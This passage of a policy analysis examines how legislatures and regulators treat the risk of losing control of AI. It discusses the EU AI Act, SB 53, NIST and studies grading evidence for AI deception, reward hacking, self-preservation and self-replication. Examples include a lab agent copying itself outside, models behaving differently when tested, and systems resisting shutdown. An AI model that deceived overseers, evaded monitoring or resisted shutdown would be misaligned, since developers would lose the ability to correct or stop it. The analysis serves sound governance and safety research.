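Some of this is due to the defence acts. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown project that publishes AGORA, found that security was the most common risk-related concept in the 147 enacted documents, followed by reliability and safety. The documents mostly commission studies, support research, assess systems or bring people together. Few place concrete requirements on AI systems, and more of them propose ways to support and organise AI development than mention any risk or harm. If other topics crowded out loss of control in Congress, they were more likely national defence and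 the promotion of AI than bias. This fits the argument that governments' ideas of what AI is for affect which dangers they ask about, but is not strong evidence for it, because a defence spending act would deal with military AI whatever its drafters imagined about the future.

Hung and colleagues offer an explanation closer to Kingdon's. Risks such as privacy breaches and security weaknesses fit regulators' existing categories, so drafters can borrow definitions and procedures. Harms get little coverage when they are technically or politically complex, build up gradually or have no clear person to hold responsible. Misalignment has at least two of these features. Environmental harm and the concentration of power, which only 21 documents mention, share some of them, which would explain why such different concerns all rank near the bottom of the list.

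They also compared the documents with the views of 272 experts on which sectors are most vulnerable to each risk, and found that federal attention followed those views unevenly, which makes it harder to read the counts as a considered ranking of dangers. For example, competitive dynamics, the risk that a race between companies or states leads them to release unsafe systems, appears in 251 documents, but only 41 describe measures against it in any detail. The model tends to overstate what documents cover, so some of the others may only urge the United States to compete.

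A wider mapping of AGORA, published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in April 2026, gave similar results. It covered about 1,000 documents, including some from US states and other countries. Security vulnerabilities, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency were among the most covered risks. AI welfare, risks from interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm were the least covered. Misalignment was in neither group. Governance failure also ranked near the top, but according to the initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model classified this category too poorly for the result to be usable. The mapping does not independently confirm the federal count, because it uses the same archive and the same kind of classification, and most of its documents are US federal ones. The initiative calls the patterns indicative and was still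 working on a systematic validation.

### Reports by state committees

Evidence from the US states gives more support to the idea that present harms leave little room for other risks. When Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) wrote *Regulating AI*, 31 states had set up committees to study AI and 18 of these had published reports, the earliest in 2020. The researchers read all 18 and noted every risk that a report explicitly named, however briefly. They then sorted the risks into the MIT categories and compared the results with the research literature MIT had used to build its list.

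None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, although 48% of the research literature did. Only one mentioned loss of human agency, compared with a third of the literature. Eleven reports discussed unfair discrimination and eight discussed inequality or declining job quality, about as often as the research literature did. Half the reports mentioned systems that work less well for some groups than for others, compared with only 17% of the literature.

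Finding no mention of misalignment is more significant here than in the federal count, which included reports on unrelated subjects such as aerial refuelling. These committees had to survey what AI might do to their state, and a single sentence about misalignment would have counted as a mention.

The comparison with researchers is somewhat unfair because the MIT list draws on publications that set out to classify AI risks, which naturally mention more dangers than a report on how a state might use chatbots. One researcher also did most of the matching of reports to categories, although in discussion with colleagues. But neither problem would easily explain a count of zero.

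Besides bias and jobs, the committees wrote about the benefits of AI, which they covered in more depth than its risks. They named no risks in their passages on farming. Several committees, including those in Georgia, New Jersey and Oregon, wanted to keep a "human in the loop". Human review does little against active loss of control, but the committees may have believed they had dealt with the question of human control.

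California's 2023 committee report, one of the 18, did not mention loss of control, yet the state's legislators went on to require reports of loss-of-control incidents. Such an omission is a poor guide to what a legislature will do later.

### Parliamentary speeches

Legislators can also discuss a risk without writing it into legislation. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used multilingual word lists to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. A language model then identified 5,317 that connected AI with work, and recorded whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted to do about it. Chueri and Törnberg checked the classifications far more thoroughly than the MIT pilot did. The model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech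 concerned AI and work in 97.8% of the 538 speeches they both classified.

Parliaments rarely discussed AI, though the share of speeches that might concern it rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18% to about 34%.

Chueri and Törnberg did not code loss of control, so their data don't show how often politicians raised it, but they do put an upper limit on it. Some 14,000 of the possible AI speeches were not about work. Even if all of these had been about loss of control, which is very unlikely, they would have made up less than 1% of what the parliaments discussed. Any explanation of why members of parliament ignored this risk in particular should take into account that most of them hardly ever spoke about AI.

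When politicians debated AI's effect on work, 55% of the responses they mentioned were about enabling adoption and investing in AI, 22% were about regulating or restricting it, 21% were about training, and only 2% were about compensating workers. Governing parties leaned further towards adoption than opposition parties did. Losing a job is a familiar harm with an obvious victim, which makes it easy to politicise according to Stone's theory, yet speakers still called for more AI much more often than for limits on it. Politicians therefore seem fairly reluctant to restrict AI in general. Remedies for loss of control would have met the same reluctance even if the evidence had been stronger, because most of them involve restricting somebody.

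Radical-left parties mostly described AI as a threat to workers and favoured regulation, Greens were divided over the remedy, and conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly saw AI as an opportunity. Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were more likely to see threats than those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany. Such differences would be expected if parties fit AI into the stories they already tell. It is unknown whether the same divisions apply to loss of control.

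### The Swedish debate

A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), does separate distant risks from immediate ones. It covers opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 pieces that mentioned AI, 74 were really about it. Three academics sorted these by hand, classifying a piece as about long-term risk if its core argument concerned hypothetical or existential dangers, and short-term risk if it concerned a concrete, present problem.

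Eleven pieces were about long-term risk, 31 about short-term risk and 32 about no risk in particular. Academics and people in industry wrote all eleven pieces on long-term risk, while politicians and campaigning or charitable organisations wrote none. Of the twelve pieces by politicians, three were about short-term risk and nine made no argument about risk. Politicians mostly left risk out altogether, rather than passing over long-term risk in favour of short-term risk.

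After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, pieces on short-term risk increased sharply and pieces on long-term risk more modestly. Very few people wrote the long-term pieces. The only mathematician among them wrote four, and no computer scientist wrote any. A Swedish politician following the debate could reasonably have concluded that the people closest to the technology were worried about other things. Acting on that conclusion would count as following respected experts, which Bachrach and Baratz distinguish from yielding to pressure. However, the study has no evidence on what politicians read or thought.

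These are only a few newspaper articles, and they show who started the public argument, not what the Swedish parliament did. Long-term risk is also a broader category than loss of control. But the pattern resembles the one in the American states, where researchers knew the subject well but officials did not mention it in their publications.

### Prominent texts and other countries

Counting every document equally hides the few that matter most. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead examines 21 prominent texts, including the EU's AI Act, the declaration of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and the safety policies of several AI companies. It scores each text from 0 to 3 on 29 kinds of risk. A score of 1 means that the text refers to the risk, 2 that it contains some provisions against it, and 3 that it also provides for enforcement.

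Alignment and control had the highest average score of the eight broad groups of risks, at 1.04. Human and societal risks (0.35) and economic risks (0.30) had the lowest. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint, but the choice of texts explains much of the result. The author picked them partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, and company policies raised the average. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, while the AI Act scored 1.3. An average of 1.04 also means little more than a mention, and monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, had almost no coverage in any of the texts. The scores are one person's judgments, but they are a useful corrective to the federal count because they suggest that the risk was more visible in the best-known texts than in ordinary ones.

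Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for the EU, the UK or China. AGORA holds some European and Chinese documents, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against treating results drawn from it as globally representative. The study of parliamentary speeches covers the UK and 17 EU countries, but not the European Parliament or China. A count might not reveal much about EU policy anyway, because the AI Act, which binds 27 countries, would carry the same weight as any other document. The Act's requirements are a much better guide to European policy than the number of other texts that mention the risk.

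## How compliance rules define a risk

The EU's AI Act follows the pattern of European product safety law. A manufacturer states what a product is for, works out whom it could hurt, tests it, files the results and is fined for doing any of this badly. These steps turn a general worry into duties an official can check, but they create no duty for a danger that does not fit them. Loss of control falls outside the Act's main procedure from the start, before anyone has to estimate how likely it is. A separate chapter on general-purpose models does cover it, and that chapter applied in late 2026, when the main procedure did not.

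### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that reads and ranks job applications. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act as it stood on 30 July 2026, sets out what the company would have to do.

The Act classifies a tool's risk by its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider here is the software company, and its instructions and sales material count as evidence of what it intended. Annex III of the Act lists the purposes that make a system high-risk, including filtering job applications. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, and a tool that scores applicants on their work histories almost certainly does.

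The company must then identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The obvious harm here is discrimination against applicants, so the company must also examine its training data for bias. It tests the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For instance, it might decide how large a gap it will tolerate between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women, then measure the tool's actual gap. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

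The company must keep technical documentation for ten years and the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. It must also sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment can complain to a national authority and, for most listed uses, ask the employer to explain the decision. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the amended law, the maximum fine for most breaches of this kind is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

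### An agent that never leaves the laboratory

Suppose an AI company builds a general-purpose agent and uses it only internally, to work on the code for its next model. This is realistic, because companies have kept models internal for months before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and cites an estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. To be useful for AI research, such an agent may need access to computing power, the company's code and information about its security and oversight systems. That access would make it better placed than almost any other system to escape control.

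The agent's intended purpose is AI research. Annex III covers areas such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, but not AI research. The high-risk duties therefore do not apply, and the company does not have to look for risks under these rules. The European Commission can add new uses to the annex, but only within the areas already listed, so adding AI research would require amending the Act.

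When the Commission decides whether to add a use to the Act's high-risk list, it must consider how autonomously the system acts, whether a human can override it, and how easily anyone can correct or reverse the outcome. These criteria are close to the features that define loss of control. But the Commission can apply them only within the areas the Act already lists, so it could add another hiring or benefits tool but not a system whose purpose lies outside those areas. If an AI company used its agent to screen its own job applicants, the agent would become high-risk, and the company would have to check whether it treated the applicants fairly.

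Adding AI research to the annex would solve only part of the problem. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which does not exclude loss of control. An agent that copied itself to an outside server while doing its assigned research would pose a risk during its intended use. But Article 9 limits the provider's duty to risks it can reasonably reduce "through the development or design of the high-risk AI system" or by supplying technical information. A sealed environment for the agent probably counts as design, but a tendency to misbehave that nobody knows how to train out would arguably fall outside the duty. The limit is fair to manufacturers, who shouldn't be responsible for dangers they can't fix, but it also removes the duty for the dangers that are least understood.

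Testing would also be difficult. Shortlisted applicants are easy to count, but there is no agreed measure of how ready an agent is to escape, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

It is also an "open question", as Pistillo puts it, whether the Act applies to the agent at all. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer or "for own use in the Union", which would seem to cover an American laboratory whose staff in Dublin use the agent. The Act does not apply if all the staff work in California and none of the agent's output reaches Europe.

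The Act also exempts systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation counts work as scientific research if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and as product-oriented research if it serves to develop a product or scale up its production. On this reading, the exemption would cover a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it, but not an agent that speeds up work on the next commercial model.

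The analogy is sensible, but no court has to follow it. Pistillo also mentions the EU's data protection regulation, whose preamble counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. A company that relied on that comparison could claim a much wider exemption.

### What human oversight requires

Article 14 of the Act resembles the missing duty. Providers must design high-risk systems so "that they can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice odd behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. This could do real good in a personnel department, where a recruiter might notice that the tool ranks everyone with a career break near the bottom, override the ranking and report the fault.

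Article 14 of the EU AI Act assumes that a system will stop when someone presses the stop button, which loss of control puts in doubt. It does not require the provider to show that the button would work on a system that was trying to keep running or had copied itself elsewhere. The Act's cybersecurity rule has a similar gap. It requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", which covers attacks by outsiders but not by the system itself.

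Article 14 also divides the duty between the provider, which builds the controls, and the customer's staff, who use them. That is the right arrangement for a faulty ranking. But if an agent had spread across several data centres, the developer's security team, the companies that owned the machines and probably a government would need to act, and Article 14 gives none of them a role.

The Act does more about passive loss of control. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These are sensible precautions against deferring to a machine in a single case, but they don't require an organisation to stay able to work without the machine.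 A welfare agency with only three caseworkers left could train them to be wary of the software, which would fully meet the duty, and still have too few staff to switch the software off.

### The separate track for general-purpose models

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models bases its rules on what a model can do, whatever its developer intends it for. Developers of the most capable models have the extra duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which is EU law's term for large-scale risks that come from these models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group.

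The Act itself mentions control only in its preamble. Recital 110 of the 2024 text published by the Council of the European Union lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international approaches had identified, along with models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital helps interpret a law but creates no duties. Article 55 does create duties, but it refers to systemic risks in general.

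Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory has to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". As Stix and colleagues point out, this wording does not imply that the loss is irreversible, so the Code covers milder cases than the International AI Safety Report does.

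Deborah Stone's theory of blame suggested that duties would cover misuse first and active loss of control later. The Code introduced duties for both at once, which counts against that part of the prediction. The Code's list leaves out passive loss of control, as the theory would predict.

Signatories must evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, including the capability to automate AI research. They must also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on any use of a model "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. For models that the Act covers, these duties apply throughout the model's life, including before its release.

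Each signatory sets its own criteria for "acceptable" risk, so two companies could test similar models and reach different conclusions. The maker of the CV tool also judges its own risk, but anyone challenging that judgment can draw on decades of discrimination law. No comparable body of law covers how much risk of escape is acceptable. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the AI Office in some other way that it has met the duty behind the Code.

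An agent used only inside the laboratory that built it is again the hard case. The duties on models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service, and an internal agent arguably meets that condition. The recital then exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. The next sentence seems to remove that exemption for the most capable models, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

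Pistillo thinks the better argument is that the Act covers internal models once they are part of a working system. Otherwise the Act would apply to a company's weaker internal systems and leave out the strongest. This is a convincing account of the law's purpose. But EU courts do not let a recital override the articles of a law, and until one of them rules on this point, a company's lawyers will have ample grounds to dispute Pistillo's reading.

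### What applied in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. According to the law's preamble, the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies to check them, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules for systems listed in Annex III, such as the CV tool, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator. The remaining high-risk rules follow in 2028.

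The dates for the chapter on general-purpose models did not change. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the chapter has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers have faced fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026, when the article on fines for model developers began to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments also widened the AI Office's enforcement role. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

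In December 2026, a company could sell a CV-screening tool in Europe without going through the Act's high-risk procedure, though ordinary discrimination and data protection law still applied. The developer of a new, highly capable model, however, had to assess the risk of losing control of it. If regulators had dealt with present harms first and put off catastrophic ones, we would expect the reverse. Late standards caused much of the delay to the high-risk rules, so this order does not show that regulators cared more about catastrophe. On the scale used for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, European law on loss of control has reached a duty, which the AI Office has the power to enforce. The office had held that power for four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use it.

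The Digital Omnibus also added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers tools sold for that purpose, as well as systems for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers have not taken adequate precautions. European lawmakers can therefore regulate a system's capabilities as well as its intended purpose.

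The word "reproducible" is important because an inspector can type a request and check the output, but nobody can establish in the same way whether an agent would escape its developer of its own accord. The images also have identifiable victims and a company to hold responsible. The ban passed little more than two years after the original Act.

### The United States, China and the voluntary standards

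Outside Europe, the most widely used frameworks let each organisation choose which risks to address. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* treats it as a form of enterprise risk management, which differs from other kinds of risk regulation in how binding it is and whom it makes accountable. The framework does not name loss of control, though it does advise that when catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. This advice is stronger than anything in the AI Act's high-risk procedure, but the framework is voluntary, and NIST's later profile for generative AI covers only risks for which evidence already exists.

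ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, works similarly, except that an outside auditor can certify the result. The organisation sets its own risk criteria, assesses its AI systems against them and records what it did. The auditor checks that this process exists and that people follow it. A laboratory could pass the audit whether it ranked an AI system's escape as its top risk or had never considered the possibility.

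California's SB 53 goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

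The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of models. The Californian law therefore clearly covers the laboratory agent, whose position in Europe is uncertain. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, which damaged computer security but physically hurt nobody, would not qualify on that ground. A more useful ground requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, by contrast, requires an actual harm,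 such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

The main weakness of SB 53 is that it holds developers to their own promises. It does not specify how safe a model must be, so a company that promises little can easily comply.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. The audits could matter more than the shorter deadline because someone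 other than the developer will examine how it handles these risks.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the longest definition of loss of control, but it has no legal force. The definition ranges from minor deviations to a system that behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity", and almost nothing so far would meet that last description. Stix and colleagues warn that, without a clear definition, false alarms over minor failures could make people more sceptical of the serious risk.

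China's AI Safety Governance Framework is more explicit about loss of control than NIST's framework or the ISO standard. A national standards committee issued it in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It warns that AI systems might in future acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from humans, and the revised version makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

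| Text | Level of treatment of loss of control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | None; human oversight is a different duty | Apply from December 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | Duty, with a definition in the Code and an authority able to enforce it | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Not named | Voluntary |
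| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not named | Voluntary; auditors can certify compliance |
| California, SB 53 | Duty, with penalties the attorney general can seek | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Duty, through safety frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Duty of the same kind, with audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Definition and a proposed duty | A bill |
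| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Mention, with a description of the danger | Guidance |

### Should rules start from uses?

One good reason to regulate AI by its uses is that a company can check whether its use is listed as high-risk in Annex III before spending anything on compliance. The July 2026 amendments extended this approach to the definition of a safety component, which is another route into the high-risk category. Lawmakers worried that the old definition was unclear and covered too many systems, so they tied it more closely to the purpose the provider declares. They kept a safeguard for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the declared purpose.

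Use is also a reasonable guide to how strict a rule should be. The same model can suggest recipes or rank asylum claims, and a rule aimed at the model would burden both uses equally. Rules about uses can also be enforced, because an inspector can open a file, compare test results with a threshold and perhaps interview a rejected applicant. A bare rule that AI must stay under control would give an inspector nothing to check. Companies could safely ignore it until control became a real problem, and a hostile official could invoke it against any model.

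Some risks arise before a system has a use to classify. The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a system goes into service or reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. This exemption is harmless for a tool that ranks CVs, since an unfair ranking hurts nobody until an employer acts on it. But an agent can do damage during a test, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

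Kaminski argued in 2023 that risk regulation typically assumes people will adopt a technology and tries to fix it so that they can, when sometimes it might be better not to use it at all. Such regulation also works best on harms that are easy to quantify. Kaminski was writing mainly about harms from systems in use and about marginalised people whose injuries such rules tend to miss, which is much closer to the concerns of ethics researchers than to those of safety researchers. But the argument supports both groups' concerns, because a procedure that requires a metric will deal poorly with both an affront to someone's dignity and a catastrophe that has never happened, for much the same reason.

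Fixed categories also give companies a reason to adjust their behavior to avoid them. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that firms learn to satisfy the formal requirements while the harm moves somewhere less visible. This could happen with the laboratory agent, because a developer that faces heavy duties when it releases a model has a reason to delay the release and use the model internally. However, Paz relies on general reasoning about complex systems and cannot yet draw on experience with the AI Act's high-risk rules, which have not started to apply.

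The Code of Practice and SB 53 show that lawmakers and regulators can attach duties to a risk of this kind without waiting for a specific use or a settled test, so it is hard to argue that loss of control could never have become a matter of compliance. The product-safety model had no place for it, and including it required a different starting point. Compliance is less certain under this approach because a developer must judge for itself how dangerous its model is, and an official who disagrees has no agreed threshold to cite.

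## The evidence regulators ask for and what exists

Regulators need a measurement to set a safety threshold. If a company appeals a fine or a blocked product, the regulator has to justify the decision to a court. Incident reports help because they prove that a harm can happen and usually identify who suffered it. Measured rates let an official compare risks and decide how much a remedy is worth. If a test is repeatable, the inspector and the company can each run it and argue about the result rather than each other's judgment. In the United States, both parties share this preference for evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to federal agencies, reports that two administrations with sharply different views on regulation both made evidence the basis of policy.

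There have been no incidents of severe loss of control, so regulators have no rate to measure. This clean record is only weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after nine successful launches. If each launch had carried a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would still have succeeded about one time in twenty, so the nine successes could not rule out that the shuttle was very dangerous. The record of AI systems is an even weaker guide, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

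Bengio and colleagues describe a different problem with repeatable tests, an "evaluation gap" in which results from before a model's release often fail to predict how it behaves in use. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it once was.

### What NIST left out

The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024) focuses on risks with an "existing empirical evidence base". It leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems". Loss of control is not among the profile's twelve risks. The closest is unhealthy relationships between people and AI systems, including over-reliance, which is relevant to passive loss of control.

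NIST explained the omission by saying that the science of AI measurement and safety was generally immature, and that future versions would add risks as evidence of them appeared. This was defensible at the time, since researchers published most of the relevant experiments later.

But NIST was less strict about weapons. The first risk on its list is that AI could help people obtain or design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST included it while reporting that language models had offered minimal help beyond a search engine in recent research on biological threats, and that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it described. If officials had ranked loss of control low only for lack of evidence, they should have treated other unproven dangers the same way. NIST could answer that researchers had at least measured the effect on weapons, even if they found little,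 and that such weapons have killed people before. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends partly on how familiar the harm is, and not only on the evidence that AI increases it.

The profile is voluntary, but its list of twelve risks can still influence what companies do. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) suggests that companies adopting the recommended measures may be able to cite them in defence against negligence claims. Their lawyers therefore have good reason to work through the listed risks but little reason to consider others.

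### Nineteen studies of eight properties

The EU's Code of Practice already required its signatories to assess loss of control when Uuk and colleagues published their paper in October 2026, but until then nobody had systematically graded the experiments on it. Uuk and colleagues used published accounts of how an AI system might escape control to identify eight properties that such a system would need. They then selected 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested for at least one of these properties. Some studies tested for several, so there were 25 assessments in all.

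Evidence from AI experiments can be judged on three kinds of validity. In an experiment on deception, for example, construct validity is whether the model deceived anyone or merely followed a prompt that invited it to. Content validity is how many of the important forms of deception the experiment covered. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

Three co-authors independently marked each assessment as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on each kind of validity, and the majority mark stood. A single "insufficient" meant the evidence was graded speculative. Two or more marks of "reasonable", with no "insufficient", made the property highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found against it. The remaining assessments counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues combined these grades into a verdict on each property,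 then checked how the verdicts would change with stricter or more lenient raters.

| Property | Meaning | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to reach a goal | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans independently | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
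| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how training or tests measure success | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
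| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Having and using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

The grade "weakly plausible" describes how strong the evidence for an event is, so a low grade does not show that the event is unlikely. Uuk and colleagues also apply the phrase to loss of control as a whole, but they mean only that the best-supported properties reach this grade and none gets a higher one. They did not combine the eight verdicts, because no tested model explains how the properties work together.

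The summary may therefore be too generous for the models studied. If a system needs all eight properties to escape control, good evidence that it lacks any one of them counts against the whole scenario, however strong the evidence for the others. Situational awareness comes closest to such a case. The only one of the 25 assessments to earn two marks of "reasonable" found that models failed tests of situational awareness. Some studies did find signs of it, but they could not rule out that the models had memorised published test questions.

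The "weakly implausible" verdict is also the one most likely to be out of date for an official using it in late 2026, because the experiments used models from mid-2025 or earlier. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly identified evaluation prompts as tests. That finding is compatible with the verdict, since recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness.

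The scores depend heavily on judgment. All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 marks. After allowing for chance, their agreement was only fair (0.24) on one statistical measure and substantial (0.67) on another, which works better when most marks are the same. Stricter scoring would leave six of the eight properties speculative, and only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible.

All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Both facts would tend to make the evidence look stronger, so the modest verdict is more credible than the same verdict from sceptics.

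Many of the experiments are also hard to interpret because researchers gave a model a goal and put it in an artificial situation in which misbehaviour was an obvious way to achieve it. The model may have been pursuing the goal, or it may have been playing the part that the prompt suggested. Uuk and colleagues cite a critique by Christopher Summerfield and others, who compare research on AI scheming with the ape language studies of the 1970s and warn against reading human-like strategy into behaviour that has simpler explanations.

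### Should the standard of proof depend on the risk?

Uuk and colleagues argue that loss of control will tend to look less proven than risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable. An investigator can show that voice cloning enables fraud with little more than a recording and proof that money was stolen. Showing that an AI system could escape permanently would require researchers to let several capabilities work together over a long period, in a system with real access to the outside world. No responsible laboratory would run the most realistic version of that experiment. Incident reports may not provide the missing evidence either, because people might be unable to detect the most severe events or recover from them. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should not apply the same standard of evidence to every type of risk.

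One objection is that this argument could excuse a lack of evidence for almost any fear. Someone who believes that chatbots are secretly coordinating through messages hidden in ordinary text could also say that the messages are too subtle to find and that a realistic test would be too dangerous. If missing evidence never counts against a theory, regulators cannot decide which theories deserve their time.

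Loss of control is easier to test than the secret messages, because researchers can test its components separately and the tests can fail. Uuk and colleagues counted five of the 25 assessments as evidence against the property being tested. However, they say that weak findings do not disconfirm the theoretical arguments, because the dangerous behaviour may emerge only in more capable systems. That may be true, but a prediction cannot be refuted if it always concerns the next generation of models. A fair version of the argument would specify in advance which properties should appear at which level of capability, and what it would mean if they did not. Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring the properties as models improve but do not set such a test.

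Their scores also suggest that the limits on realistic experiments explain less of the weakness in the evidence than one might expect. No assessment earned "reasonable" for external validity, but under their rules a study could reach the top grade, "highly plausible", without it by measuring the right property (construct validity) and covering it broadly. Five assessments that found evidence for a property passed on construct validity but missed the top grade because they covered too little of the property. Broader laboratory tests could fix that, and some of them would probably be quite safe. Regulators can therefore make some allowance for the lack of experiments that nobody should run, while still expecting researchers to improve the ones they can run.

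How much allowance regulators should make for weak evidence depends on what they intend to do with it. Weak evidence of a catastrophic risk is enough to justify paying for better tests, since the results could change a later and more expensive decision, but it is a poor basis for closing down an industry. Uuk and colleagues call for sustained investment in evaluation and warn regulators not to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence.

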